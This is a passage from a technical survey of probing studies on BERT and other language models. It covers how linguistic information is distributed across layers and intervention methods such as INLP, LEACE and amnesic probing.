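Voita and Titov also trained edge probes on a version of ELMo that kept its trained embeddings but had random weights above them. Each cell gives accuracy and online code length in thousands of bits:

| Task | Layer 0 | Random weights, layer 1 | Trained, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9%, 1,149 | 77.6%, 1,081 | 86.4%, 570 |
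| Type of grammatical link | 80.9%, 175 | 90.3%, 106 | 94.0%, 74 |
| Semantic role | 81.1%, 381 | 84.4%, 365 | 91.9%, 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9%, 60 | 90.7%, 65 | 92.9%, 51 |

For part of speech, the random model is only 2.1 points behind the trained one, but its code is 50% longer. This baseline is needed because a random layer also mixes neighbouring words into each vector, so training may not account for the whole rise from 91.3% to 97.8%.

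Voita and Titov report that even random context works better than the embeddings alone (layer 0). Coreference is an exception in their results, where the online code is longer for the random model (65,000 bits) than for layer 0 (60,000 bits).

### Can a later layer contain more information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the advice to keep probes simple. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a vector $R$. A probe $q$ can only give a lower bound on it:

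$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty left after seeing it, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average loss per label in bits. If $H(T)$ is 3 bits, a linear probe with a loss of 0.4 shows that the vector holds at least 2.6 bits about the label, and a network with a loss of 0.3 raises this to 2.7. On this view, one should always use the best probe available. It also follows that "the vectors encode the property" and "the probe has learned the task" are not competing explanations, because a probe can learn the task only from information in the vectors.

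The definition has an awkward consequence. BERT computes the vectors at each layer from those at the layer before, with no other input. By the data-processing inequality, a fixed computation can't add information about anything outside it:

$$I(T;X^{\ell+1})\le I(T;X^{\ell})\le I(T;\text{sentence})$$

$X^\ell$ stands for all the vectors at layer $\ell$. A single token's vector can gain information, since attention brings it in from other tokens. But Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two tokens in different contexts ever get the same vector, which seems reasonable if one ignores rounding. Each vector then identifies its whole sentence. If this already holds after the first block, every later vector of "bear" contains all the information that the sentence gives about its part of speech. A probe's accuracy may then rise from layer 1 to layer 8 without any increase in that information.

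Pimentel and colleagues suggest measuring how much a contextual vector adds to the word alone. They replace the vector with a fixed embedding $c(R)$ for its word type and train the best probe they can on each:

$$\text{gain}=H_{q_2}(T\mid c(R))-H_{q_1}(T\mid R)$$

If the probe's loss is 0.3 bits with the fixed embedding and 0.2 bits with BERT, the estimated gain is 0.1 bits. For part of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than the fixed embedding in only five of eleven languages. For types of grammatical link, BERT's estimate was higher in every language, but by at most 12%. The researchers conclude that part of speech is a poor test of contextual vectors because most words are not very ambiguous.

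Information in this sense is not what most people want from a layer-by-layer curve, however. An encrypted text contains as much information as the original, but nobody can read it without the key. What changes between layers is how easily a particular kind of reader can get at the information. Pimentel and colleagues themselves say that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction. One way to get it is to fix the set $V$ of allowed probes, for instance all linear classifiers:

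$$I_V=H(T)-\min_{q\in V}H_q(T\mid R)$$

The information a linear probe can extract, $I_V$, can grow with depth. Let nouns lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and verbs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. The vector determines the label, so it holds 1 bit of information about it. But a linear probe gets its lowest average cross-entropy by giving both labels a probability of 50% everywhere, so $I_V$ is 0. If the next block adds a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two, that coordinate is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. The vector still holds 1 bit of information about the label, and a linear probe can now extract it.

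A property that a linear probe can extract easily is also easier for BERT to use, because an attention head in the next block applies a linear map to each vector too. The head can pick out the third coordinate directly, while the product would take further computation. This is a good reason to compare layers with linear probes, as long as any claim about the results names the probe. Hewitt concedes in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, his account of the method, that a probe only tests whether the model encodes a property "in a manner extractable by my probe".

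### Properties that the training task did not need

Even a property that is easy to extract may have no role in the model's task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on tasks that required a property (tense, subject number or object number) with models trained on tasks that didn't. In one experiment, the models learned their word embeddings from scratch, so that pretrained embeddings couldn't supply the property. Probes of these models did about equally well whether or not the task had required the property.

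The paper also describes a way to test this with synthetic data, where the property is whether a sentence contains a certain character. In four versions of the data, the character is random noise, correlates with another feature unrelated to the answer, partly explains the answer, or fully explains it. If a probe scores about the same in all four, its score doesn't measure how much the task depends on the property.

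In BERT, the residual connections can carry the difference between "door" and "doors" up from layer 0 whether or not any later block uses it. A probe for singular and plural could therefore score highly at layer 9 even if the distinction had no effect on BERT's predictions.

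## What probes say about early, middle and late layers

Researchers have trained probes for many properties at every layer of BERT to see whether the model handles them in a fixed order. The best-known answer is that the lower layers represent surface features, such as which words a sentence contains, the middle layers represent syntax, and the upper layers represent meaning. This claim comes mainly from two 2019 studies. They used different tasks and different ways of matching a task to a layer, so an objection to one doesn't always apply to the other.

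### The claim

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, trained classifiers on each layer of BERT-base for ten tasks from SentEval, a standard set of tests for sentence vectors. They concluded that surface information is at the bottom, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, list the layer at which each task did best:

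| Group | Task | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 |
| Surface | Which word from a fixed list the sentence contains | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of phrases at the top of the tree | 7 |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 9 |
| Semantic | Subject singular or plural | 6 |
| Semantic | Object singular or plural | 7 |
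| Semantic | Tense of the main verb | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether two clauses have changed places | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 12 |

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) compared BERT with older language software, which often worked as a pipeline of separate steps. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues trained edge probes on BERT-base and BERT-large for these steps and two further tasks, one on finer properties of semantic roles and one on relations between two entities.

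*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* reports that the tasks appear in the order of the traditional pipeline, with part of speech in the lower layers, followed by parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Its abstract also describes these steps as "localizable", which is a stronger claim than saying they come in order.

Individual sentences don't always follow the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes first label "toronto" as a place, then switch to an organisation, the team, in layers 3–7. But they identify its semantic role, as the one being beaten, by layers 2–3. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", they first label "today" as a common noun and a date. They change the part of speech to a proper noun in layers 3–5 and the date to an organisation in layers 4–5. Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can revise a low-level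 decision using higher-level information, which a strict pipeline can't do.

### Centre of gravity and expected layer

Tenney and colleagues used two numbers to say where in the network a task belongs. For the centre of gravity, a probe receives a weighted sum of a token's vectors from all layers and learns the weights $s_\ell$ during training:

$$h_i=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s_\ell\,x_i^\ell,\qquad E_s=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\,s_\ell$$

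Here $L$ is the number of blocks and $\gamma$ is a learned scale. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the centre of gravity $E_s$ is the weighted average of the layer numbers. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on layers 0–4 give a centre of gravity of 2. So do weights of 0.5 on layer 0 and 0.5 on layer 4, although that probe doesn't use layer 2.

The expected layer is calculated from a series of probes. The probe for layer $\ell$ can mix the vectors from layers 0 to $\ell$, so each probe can use one more layer than the one before. The gain for layer $\ell$ is the improvement in score over the previous probe. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains. Aoyama and Schneider later used the same measure for masked-word predictions.

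Suppose the scores at layers 0–4 are 80, 90, 95, 96 and 96. The gains are 10, 5, 1 and 0, and the expected layer is

$$\frac{1\times10+2\times5+3\times1+4\times0}{10+5+1+0}=\frac{23}{16}=1.44$$

The expected layer leaves out the 80 points the probe scored without any context. It also doesn't show how the gains are distributed. Scores of 80, 93, 94, 94 and 96 give the same expected layer of 1.44, but they include a 2-point gain at the last layer, where the previous example had none. In a 12-layer model, a task that improves equally at layers 1 and 12 and nowhere else has an expected layer of 6.5.

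A drop in score can push the expected layer below 1, even though the first possible gain is at layer 1. For example, scores of 80, 90 and 86 give gains of 10 at layer 1 and −4 at layer 2, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 − 2 × 4)/6 = 0.33. If the score measured only the available information, it would never drop, because each probe can use all the layers that the previous one could. Niu and colleagues found that drops are common and substantial in Tenney's results. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the extra layer makes the probe overfit, so the gains partly measure how well the probe generalises.

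In BERT-large, which has 24 blocks, the expected layers run from about 3 for part of speech to about 10 for the most semantic tasks, so all are in the lower half of the model. The centres of gravity all lie between about 12 and 16. Equal weights on layers 0–24 would give 12, so the probes weighted some layers only mildly more than others.

Learned weights are also an uncertain guide because neighbouring layers are so similar. If layers 6 and 7 held identical vectors, the probe could put a weight of 0.4 on either one and make the same predictions. A recent result from Batra and colleagues adds to the doubt. Their probes on [CLS] vectors from 12 encoders averaged 0.683 with a learned mixture of all layers, compared with 0.692 with the last layer alone.

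### Spread or depth?

Niu and colleagues tested how well each of Tenney's measures matches the pipeline order of the eight tasks. The expected layer correlates strongly with that order (0.933). The centre of gravity correlates only weakly (0.319), and with eight tasks this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

They also interpret the expected layer differently. Suppose that in BERT-large one task makes equal gains at layers 1–5 and none afterwards, while another makes equal gains at all 24 layers. The expected layers are 3 and 12.5. Both tasks start to improve at layer 1, but the second looks much deeper because it keeps improving for longer.

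Results from Niu and colleagues fit this reading. The largest gain comes within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. They measured how far each task's gains are from an even spread over the layers. This distance has a correlation of −0.869 with the pipeline order, almost as strong as the expected layer's correlation, so tasks later in the pipeline have more evenly spread gains.

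A third test compared the size of the gains with layer depth in each task. Tenney and colleagues published the gains only as bar charts, so Niu and colleagues worked from the ranks of the bars. In every task, the gains tended to shrink with depth. The rank correlation was strongest for part of speech (0.66) and weakest for relations between entities (0.26).

This objection mainly counts against the claim that each step has its own place in the network. A weaker version of the order still holds, in that tasks later in the pipeline benefit from additional layers for longer. Niu and colleagues go further and argue that the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

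### Are syntax and meaning at different depths?

In 2020, Rogers and colleagues called Jawahar's conclusion surprising because performance peaked at the last layer on only one semantic task. On three others, it peaked around the middle layers and then dropped considerably.

Niu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a task's best layer and its group (surface, syntactic or semantic). It is 0.596 for all ten tasks, but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The surface tasks raise the correlation because both peak at lower layers than the other eight, which puts all 16 of those pairs in the predicted order. In the 15 pairs of a syntactic task and a semantic one, the semantic task peaks later in 8, earlier in 3 and at the same layer in 4.

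Some of these peaks are barely higher than the accuracy at nearby layers. For tense, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differs by only 0.3 points, so the peak at layer 9 means little. When Niu and colleagues assigned each task to a different layer to maximize combined accuracy, the correlation between the syntactic and semantic groups fell to 0.049.

The result also depends heavily on which tasks count as semantic. A reviewer of Niu and colleagues' paper asked why tense, subject number and object number were included, since they are arguably matters of grammar, and the researchers agreed. Moving these three tasks to the syntactic group leaves only two semantic tasks, which peak at layers 9 and 12. When each is paired with each syntactic task, the semantic task peaks later in 10 of the 12 pairs and ties in the other two, which raises the correlation from 0.27 to 0.60. The same ten peaks can therefore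 support or undermine the claim, and two tasks are too few to represent meaning in general.

Labels also matter within a single task. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, probed BERT for semantic roles under several annotation schemes and found that the results by layer depend on the scheme, so a statement such as "semantic roles are at layer 7" is incomplete unless it names the scheme. In "she sold him soup" and "he bought soup from her", PropBank labels the subject ARG0 both times, while FrameNet labels her the seller and him the buyer in both sentences. A PropBank probe can therefore rely more on finding the subject, while a FrameNet probe needs more of the verb's meaning.

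### GridLoc

Jawahar's classifiers and Tenney's layer weights treat all sentences alike. Niu and colleagues designed a probe called GridLoc that can choose different layers and tokens for each sentence. It works in three steps:

1. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the token vectors and gives each token a weight $a_i^\ell$. The weighted sum is one vector for the sentence at that layer.
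2. The probe gives each of these vectors a weight $b_\ell$ and adds them up.
3. A small classifier predicts the label from the result.

$$\hat h^\ell=\sum_i a_i^\ell x_i^\ell,\qquad \tilde h=\sum_\ell b_\ell\,\hat h^\ell$$

The token weights add up to 1 within each layer, and the layer weights add up to 1 within each sentence. Averaging the layer weights over sentences can make a property look spread across layers even when the probe relies mostly on one layer for each sentence. This happens, for example, if the probe puts 80% of its weight on layer 3 for one sentence and 80% on layer 11 for another.

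The GridLoc experiments on uncased BERT-base covered all ten SentEval tasks, with 20 random seeds per task and 30 rounds of training per seed. Surface tasks again used the lower layers, while the syntactic and semantic tasks overlapped in the layers they used. The rank correlation with the three task groups was 0.503 for all tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. Each task contributed 600 results, but the 30 rounds of one run are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 600 independent results would provide.

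The layer with the highest weight varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 layers for tree depth and 2.4 for tense. It also varied between seeds, so a layer preference found in one run may not appear in another. For swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first run had a cluster of sentences that relied mainly on layer 12. In one run of the replaced-word task, the average layer weights took about 15 rounds of training to settle.

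The choice of token was much more stable. For nine of the ten tasks, the probe usually attended to the same token at every layer, and the choice made sense:

- For sentence length, it used [CLS].
- For tense, it used the verb or an ending such as "##ed".
- For the number of the subject or object, it used the noun or its ending.
- For swapped words, it used the words that had changed places.
- For swapped clauses, it used the conjunction.

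Mohebbi and colleagues had found much the same using gradients, except that their sentence-length probe relied on [SEP] and the full stop because they had left out [CLS]. Because two methods agree, this finding is more reliable than the layer preferences.

Tree depth was the exception. For this task, the probe's attention to prepositions was mostly in low layers (3.2 on average), while the average was 5.0 for verbs and 7.3 for nouns. Niu and colleagues see this as evidence that information about part of speech, a single step of the pipeline, is spread over different layers. They also argue that it shows BERT has linguistic knowledge, because the labels for tree depth don't include parts of speech. That conclusion may be too strong, since English has few prepositions and a probe can recognise "of" and "to" as individual words without any general category. The layer weights also need to be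 read with caution, because attention weights don't directly measure what a result depends on.

### Other languages and other tasks

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) tested whether the pipeline order holds outside English by probing a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT on four tasks, using six datasets. Both models roughly followed the order, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the English checkpoint. But the most informative layers came consistently earlier in the multilingual model. A finding about one layer of a BERT model may therefore not apply to the same layer of another, even if both have 12 blocks.

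The same study analysed part-of-speech tagging more closely and found that the information for this task is spread over several layers. This supports the objection to localisation but doesn't change the rough order of the tasks. In practice, it can make sense to combine layers instead of picking the one with the highest overall score.

Even for part of speech, results differ on which layers matter most. Rogers and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues (2019) got the best results for part of speech and for finding short phrases in the middle layers of BERT, not the lowest ones. The studies used different tasks and measures. Probing one layer at a time shows where accuracy is highest, while the expected layer depends on where most of the improvement happens. If accuracy rises from 88% to 95% by layer 2 and then slowly reaches 97% at layer 7, it peaks in the middle layers even though most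 of the gain comes early.

### Words and endings in 25 models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT-base to GPT-style models with 8 billion parameters, for two properties. One is a word's lexeme, or dictionary form, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked". The other is its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They used complete sentences and represented each word by its last piece. These are the accuracies of linear probes on English text, in per cent, by depth in the model:

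| Model and property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, inflection | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-2 Small, inflection | 93.9 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| BERT-base, lexeme | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, lexeme | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
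| GPT-2 Small, lexeme | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, lexeme | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

Inflection is easy to read at every depth in all these models. The lexeme is easiest to read in the lowest layers, which fits the part of the 2019 claim that puts surface information there. Probes on the output of attention alone did worse than probes on the full vectors at nearly all depths, especially for the lexeme. This suggests the residual connection preserves much of the information about a word.

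Probe accuracy on the lexeme falls furthest in DeBERTa, a later encoder trained to spot tokens that another model has replaced. Unlike BERT, DeBERTa doesn't have to predict a word at its last layer, which may be why it keeps less of the lexeme there. Much of the apparent difference between encoders and large GPT-style models could come from the width of their vectors. Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers and BERT-base's have 768, so a linear probe on Llama has over five times as many weights for each word. GPT-2 Small's vectors are the same width as BERT-base's, and it ends up at nearly the same accuracy.

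Li and Subramani also trained small networks with 64 hidden units. For the lexeme, these were slightly more accurate than linear probes at most depths, but less selective. They conclude that the lexeme becomes harder to read linearly with depth. The falling linear scores support that, but if the information had only changed to a non-linear form, we would expect the networks to be clearly more accurate than the linear probes in the late layers. The networks may also be too narrow for the task, since they have only 64 units to represent a large number of possible lexemes.

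Selectivity is hard to interpret for both properties. For the lexeme in BERT-base, it stays between 0.09 and 0.13, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the high early accuracy reflects surface correlations. But the real and control tasks here both mostly require recognising the word, so the difference in accuracy between them would be small whatever BERT had learned. For inflection, selectivity rises with depth from 0.35 to 0.61, although accuracy on the real task is almost the same in the first and last layers. As in ELMo, the rise comes from the control task, where accuracy falls from about 59% to 34%.

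The pattern also held in Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. In Turkish, accuracy for the lexeme fell from 0.95 to 0.25. None of the models for these languages was encoder-only like BERT, so the result is weak evidence about encoders outside English. Most errors in all languages involved rare words or rare inflections. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the lexeme task is harder because it has far more classes than the inflection task, which could explain part of the gap.

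### Where practical tasks do best

Batra and colleagues tested which layer is best for practical tasks such as classifying sentiment or comparing two sentences. In their encoders, the median best layer was 73% of the way up, which is about layer 9 in BERT-base. In half of the runs, the best layer was between 48% and 92% of the way up.

A median can hide as much as an expected layer. These are the shares of runs that peaked in each third, for all 25 models in the study:

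| Task | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying one text | 42.2% | 9.8% | 48.1% |
| Comparing two texts | 13.3% | 30.4% | 56.3% |
| Rating the similarity of two texts | 13.4% | 40.2% | 46.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.3% | 34.4% | 32.2% |

Hardly any classification runs peak in the middle third of the layers, so using the middle layers would suit few of them. Most of the early peaks come from averaged token vectors, and most of the late ones come from [CLS].

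Several layers often score almost the same, which also makes the exact peak less important. Batra and colleagues looked for the earliest layer that scored within one point of the best. In ordinary masked-word models, this layer was in the first third of the network in 60.4% of classification runs and 42.0% of runs that compared two texts, but in only 3.1% of runs that rated similarity. Rating similarity thus seems to need more layers. This fits a loose version of the 2019 claim, though all the similarity runs used a single token to represent the text, which tends to favour late layers.

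They also built a tool that chooses a layer without labelled data, the Stable Geometry Index (SGI). It computes four scores at each layer from a sample of vectors, rescales them across the layers, and picks the layer with the highest total:

$$G_\ell=R_\ell+C_\ell+S_\ell+P_\ell$$

- $R_\ell$ is high when the singular values, which measure the spread along each principal direction, don't follow a simple power law.
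- $C_\ell$ is high when many directions have a similar spread. Batra and colleagues measure this by the effective rank, which is 4 for singular values of (1, 1, 1, 1) and 2.9 for (5, 1, 1, 1).
- $S_\ell$ is high when the smallest spread isn't tiny compared with the largest, and when the intrinsic dimension is high.
- $P_\ell$ favours layers around 80% of the way up, where earlier probing studies had found good results.

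Batra and colleagues tested the index on 383 combinations of encoder, dataset and probe type. The layers it selected scored 1.20 points higher on average than the last layer (95% interval 0.85 to 1.54). Always choosing the best layer would have gained 3.00 points. The selected layer was among the three best 51.7% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the last layer. The gain was largest for averaged token vectors (2.48 points) and smallest for [CLS] vectors (0.58).

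The index needs no labels for the new task, but its $P_\ell$ term draws on earlier studies that did use labels. Without that term, the gain falls to 0.73 points. The main comparison doesn't include a simple rule such as always using layer 9 or 10, so it isn't clear how much the geometry improves on a fixed choice. Where labels exist, testing all the layers on a validation set is still safer.

### The three thirds of BERT-base

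A word's identity is easiest to read in the **early layers (1–4)**. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because Li and Subramani's probing results agree with Brunner and colleagues' token recovery results and with the surface task results in both Jawahar's study and GridLoc. These layers also hold more than surface information. Probes already identify inflection with 97% accuracy a quarter of the way up the model, and in BERT-large the largest gains on Tenney's tasks, including the semantic ones, came in the first four layers.

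Probes for sentence structure tend to do best in the **middle layers (5–8)**. Probes for tree depth and top-level phrases peak at layers 6 and 7, and Hewitt and Manning's best result for BERT-base came from layer 7. This is moderately good evidence that the middle layers represent parse trees. The evidence that they represent syntax rather than meaning is weak, because the peaks for syntactic and semantic tasks overlap and depend on how one labels the tasks. Three of the SentEval tasks peak at layer 9, just outside this range, but the cutoff is only a convention.

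**Late layers (9–12).** Probes can best read BERT's predicted word from these layers. The evidence for this is strong, because the training task requires it and Wallat and colleagues found that accuracy on facts rises most steeply after layer 8. Probes for some tasks that depend on meaning also score highest here. Accuracy on word senses rose with every layer in Coenen and colleagues' test, and accuracy on the replaced-word task peaked at layer 12. However, the replaced-word task closely resembles BERT's training, so its result may reflect word prediction more than a general representation of meaning. The evidence for a separate semantic stage in the late layers is therefore weak. Amnesic probing, which removes a property and measures the effect on BERT's predictions, also ranks the layers differently from ordinary probes.

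## Testing whether the model uses what was found

A property that a probe can read may have no effect on BERT's output, because the residual connection can carry information to higher layers even if no later block uses it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes a functional encoding, which the model relies on, from a spurious one, which only the probe detects.

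To test whether the model uses a property found in its vectors, researchers run a sentence up to some layer, change a vector there, run the remaining layers, and compare the new prediction with the original. The task has to require the property; otherwise, a lack of effect doesn't show that the model doesn't use it. The change should also affect the property and as little else as possible, which is harder to achieve.

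### Projecting a property out

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, removes a property by using probes against themselves. It trains a linear classifier for the property and takes its weight vector $w$. Then it subtracts from every vector the part that lies along $w$:

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The classifier now gives every vector the same score, but another classifier may still find the property in a different direction. INLP therefore trains a new one on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label.

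Take four nouns in two dimensions that differ in number and in topic. The directions (1, 2) and (1, 1) both separate singular from plural perfectly:

| Noun | Vector | After removing (1, 2) | After removing (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, animals | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Singular, music | (−1, 3) | (−2, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| Plural, animals | (1, −3) | (2, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Plural, music | (−3, −1) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) |

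For (3, 1) and $w$ = (1, 2), the dot product is 5 and the squared length of $w$ is 5, so the projection subtracts (1, 2) once and leaves (2, −1). The plural animal noun lands on the same point because the projection removes number while leaving topic intact.

If the classifier finds (1, 1) instead, the removal is incomplete. All four points now lie on one line, and a cutoff on that line still classifies three of the four nouns correctly. INLP therefore makes a second pass, which removes the only direction left and puts every noun at (0, 0). This erases the topic along with the number, although only the number was meant to be removed.

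### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) replaces this sequence of classifiers with one formula. It proves that a linear classifier trained with a standard loss such as cross-entropy can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. These losses are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss on the class's mean. If all classes have the same mean, the classifier therefore can't do better than guessing its output for that mean every time.

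One therefore only has to make the means equal, with as small a change to the vectors as possible. For two classes, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$x'=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the vectors. A simpler method, mean projection, leaves out $\Sigma^{-1}$. It also makes the means equal but changes the vectors more.

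Suppose two equally common classes have means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and within each class the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. Mean projection moves the vector (10, 1) to (4.5, −4.5). LEACE moves it only to (8.1, −0.9), because the first coordinate varies so much within each class that a large value is weak evidence of the class. In BERT, an outlier dimension with high variance can behave like the first coordinate.

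LEACE also removes far fewer directions than INLP. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE needs to remove at most one direction for a property with two values. For twelve parts of speech, it needs to remove at most eleven, whereas the INLP experiment described below removed up to 264.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that a linear score can still be informative when the class means are equal. If a score is 1, 1 and −2 for three nouns and 0 for three verbs, both means are 0, but a noun outscores a verb in two thirds of the pairs. Non-linear information can also remain. In the earlier example where only the product of two coordinates separates nouns from verbs, the means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing.

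### Flipping, swapping and zeroing

Instead of removing a property, one can reverse it. In the table of nouns, (3, 1) consists of (1, 2), which holds the number, and (2, −1), which holds the topic. Subtracting the first part from the second instead of adding it gives (1, −3), the plural noun on the same topic. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, do this for every direction $w$ that INLP finds:

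$$x^{\pm}=x_N\pm\alpha\sum_{w}\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

$x_N$ is what remains after the projection, the sign sets the value that all the classifiers will predict, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha$ = 1 the result is an exact mirror image, while $\alpha$ = 4 turns (3, 1) into (−2, −9), which is far from all the nouns. *MidSteer* (2026) derives a similar switch for generative models, using a map that reverses the covariance between the vectors and the concept, whereas LEACE sets it to zero.

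A related method adds the difference between two class means, $\delta$, to a token's vector. Li and Subramani used this to change a word's inflection, for example from past tense to the "-ing" form. In most models, moderate strengths changed the category predicted by a probe, though in DeBERTa-v3-large the method suddenly became less effective about three quarters of the way up the layers. They did not judge success by the model's output. Adding $\lambda\delta$ raises the score of a linear classifier with weights $w$ by $\lambda\,w\cdot\delta$ whether or not the model uses the direction, so a large enough $\lambda$ will flip the probe wherever $w\cdot\delta$ is positive. The result therefore describes the geometry of inflection but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

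Swapping avoids the need to find a direction. One runs two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy near the car [MASK] happy" and "The boys near the car [MASK] happy", and saves the vector of "boy" at layer 3. Then one runs the second sentence again and puts the saved vector in place of the vector of "boys". Suppose the probability of "is" rather than "are" is 95% in the first sentence, 5% in the second and 77% after the swap. The swap has then closed

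$$\frac{0.77-0.05}{0.95-0.05}=80\%$$

of the gap. Repeating this for every position and layer shows where the difference between the sentences affects the prediction. The new vector is one that BERT really produced, though in another context. The swap transfers everything that distinguishes the two vectors, so the conclusion is only as specific as the sentence pair.

Zeroing, the crudest intervention, replaces a token's whole vector with zeros or sets a block's sublayer outputs to zero so that only the residual connection passes information on. In BERT, the next block fills a zeroed token's position again. It computes the token's query from the bias alone, adds the attention output, and normalises the sum to full length, which leaves a mixture of other tokens that no real sentence would have put there. Replacing the vector with the layer's average is less disruptive because it keeps what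 all tokens share. Value zeroing, the context-mixing measure, is less disruptive still because it leaves the token's own vector unchanged.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to uncased BERT-base. They removed six properties from the final layer, one at a time, and measured how often the masked-word head still gave the right word. They did this for visible words, which BERT only has to repeat, and for masked ones, which it has to predict. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

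| Property | Directions removed, visible / masked | Visible: property removed | Visible: random | Masked: property removed | Masked: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94% | | 57–58% | |
| Type of grammatical link | 738 / 820 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 / 675 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 / 240 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
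| Entity label | 133 / 95 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 / 35 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 22 / 52 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that probes can read but the model apparently doesn't use. Probes found them in the visible words' vectors with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, yet removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage caused by removing the property.

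Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical links, part of speech and entity labels all matter for word prediction, but the evidence for grammatical links is much weaker than for the other two. For visible words, removing the grammatical-link directions lowered the score by 87 points, and removing random directions lowered it by 82. For masked words, the reported count of removed directions is 820 (the number of INLP rounds times the number of labels), which exceeds the vector's 768 dimensions. Both removals wiped out the whole vector, so the random control did exactly as badly.

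A second control tests whether INLP removed more than the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy on visible words returned to 97.3%. For grammatical links, it reached only 73.8%, so INLP had removed other information too. Adding the labels to an undamaged model also raised its accuracy by 3–4 points, which makes the recovery to 97.3% less impressive.

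Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy mainly on function words. At masked positions, accuracy dropped from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. The model began predicting content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and" in one sentence.

### What amnesic probing says about layers

Elazar and colleagues then removed properties at intermediate layers and let the rest of BERT run. For visible words, the largest losses relative to the random control came at layer 11, with 31 points for entity labels and 41 for the 12 parts of speech. A late peak fits the pipeline order for entity labels but not for part of speech, which the pipeline puts first and which probes could predict with over 80% accuracy at every layer.

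The order was different for masked words. Removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, removing entity labels at layer 4, and removing phrase boundaries at layers 5–7. Part of speech comes early here, but entity labels come before phrase boundaries, which again differs from the pipeline's order.

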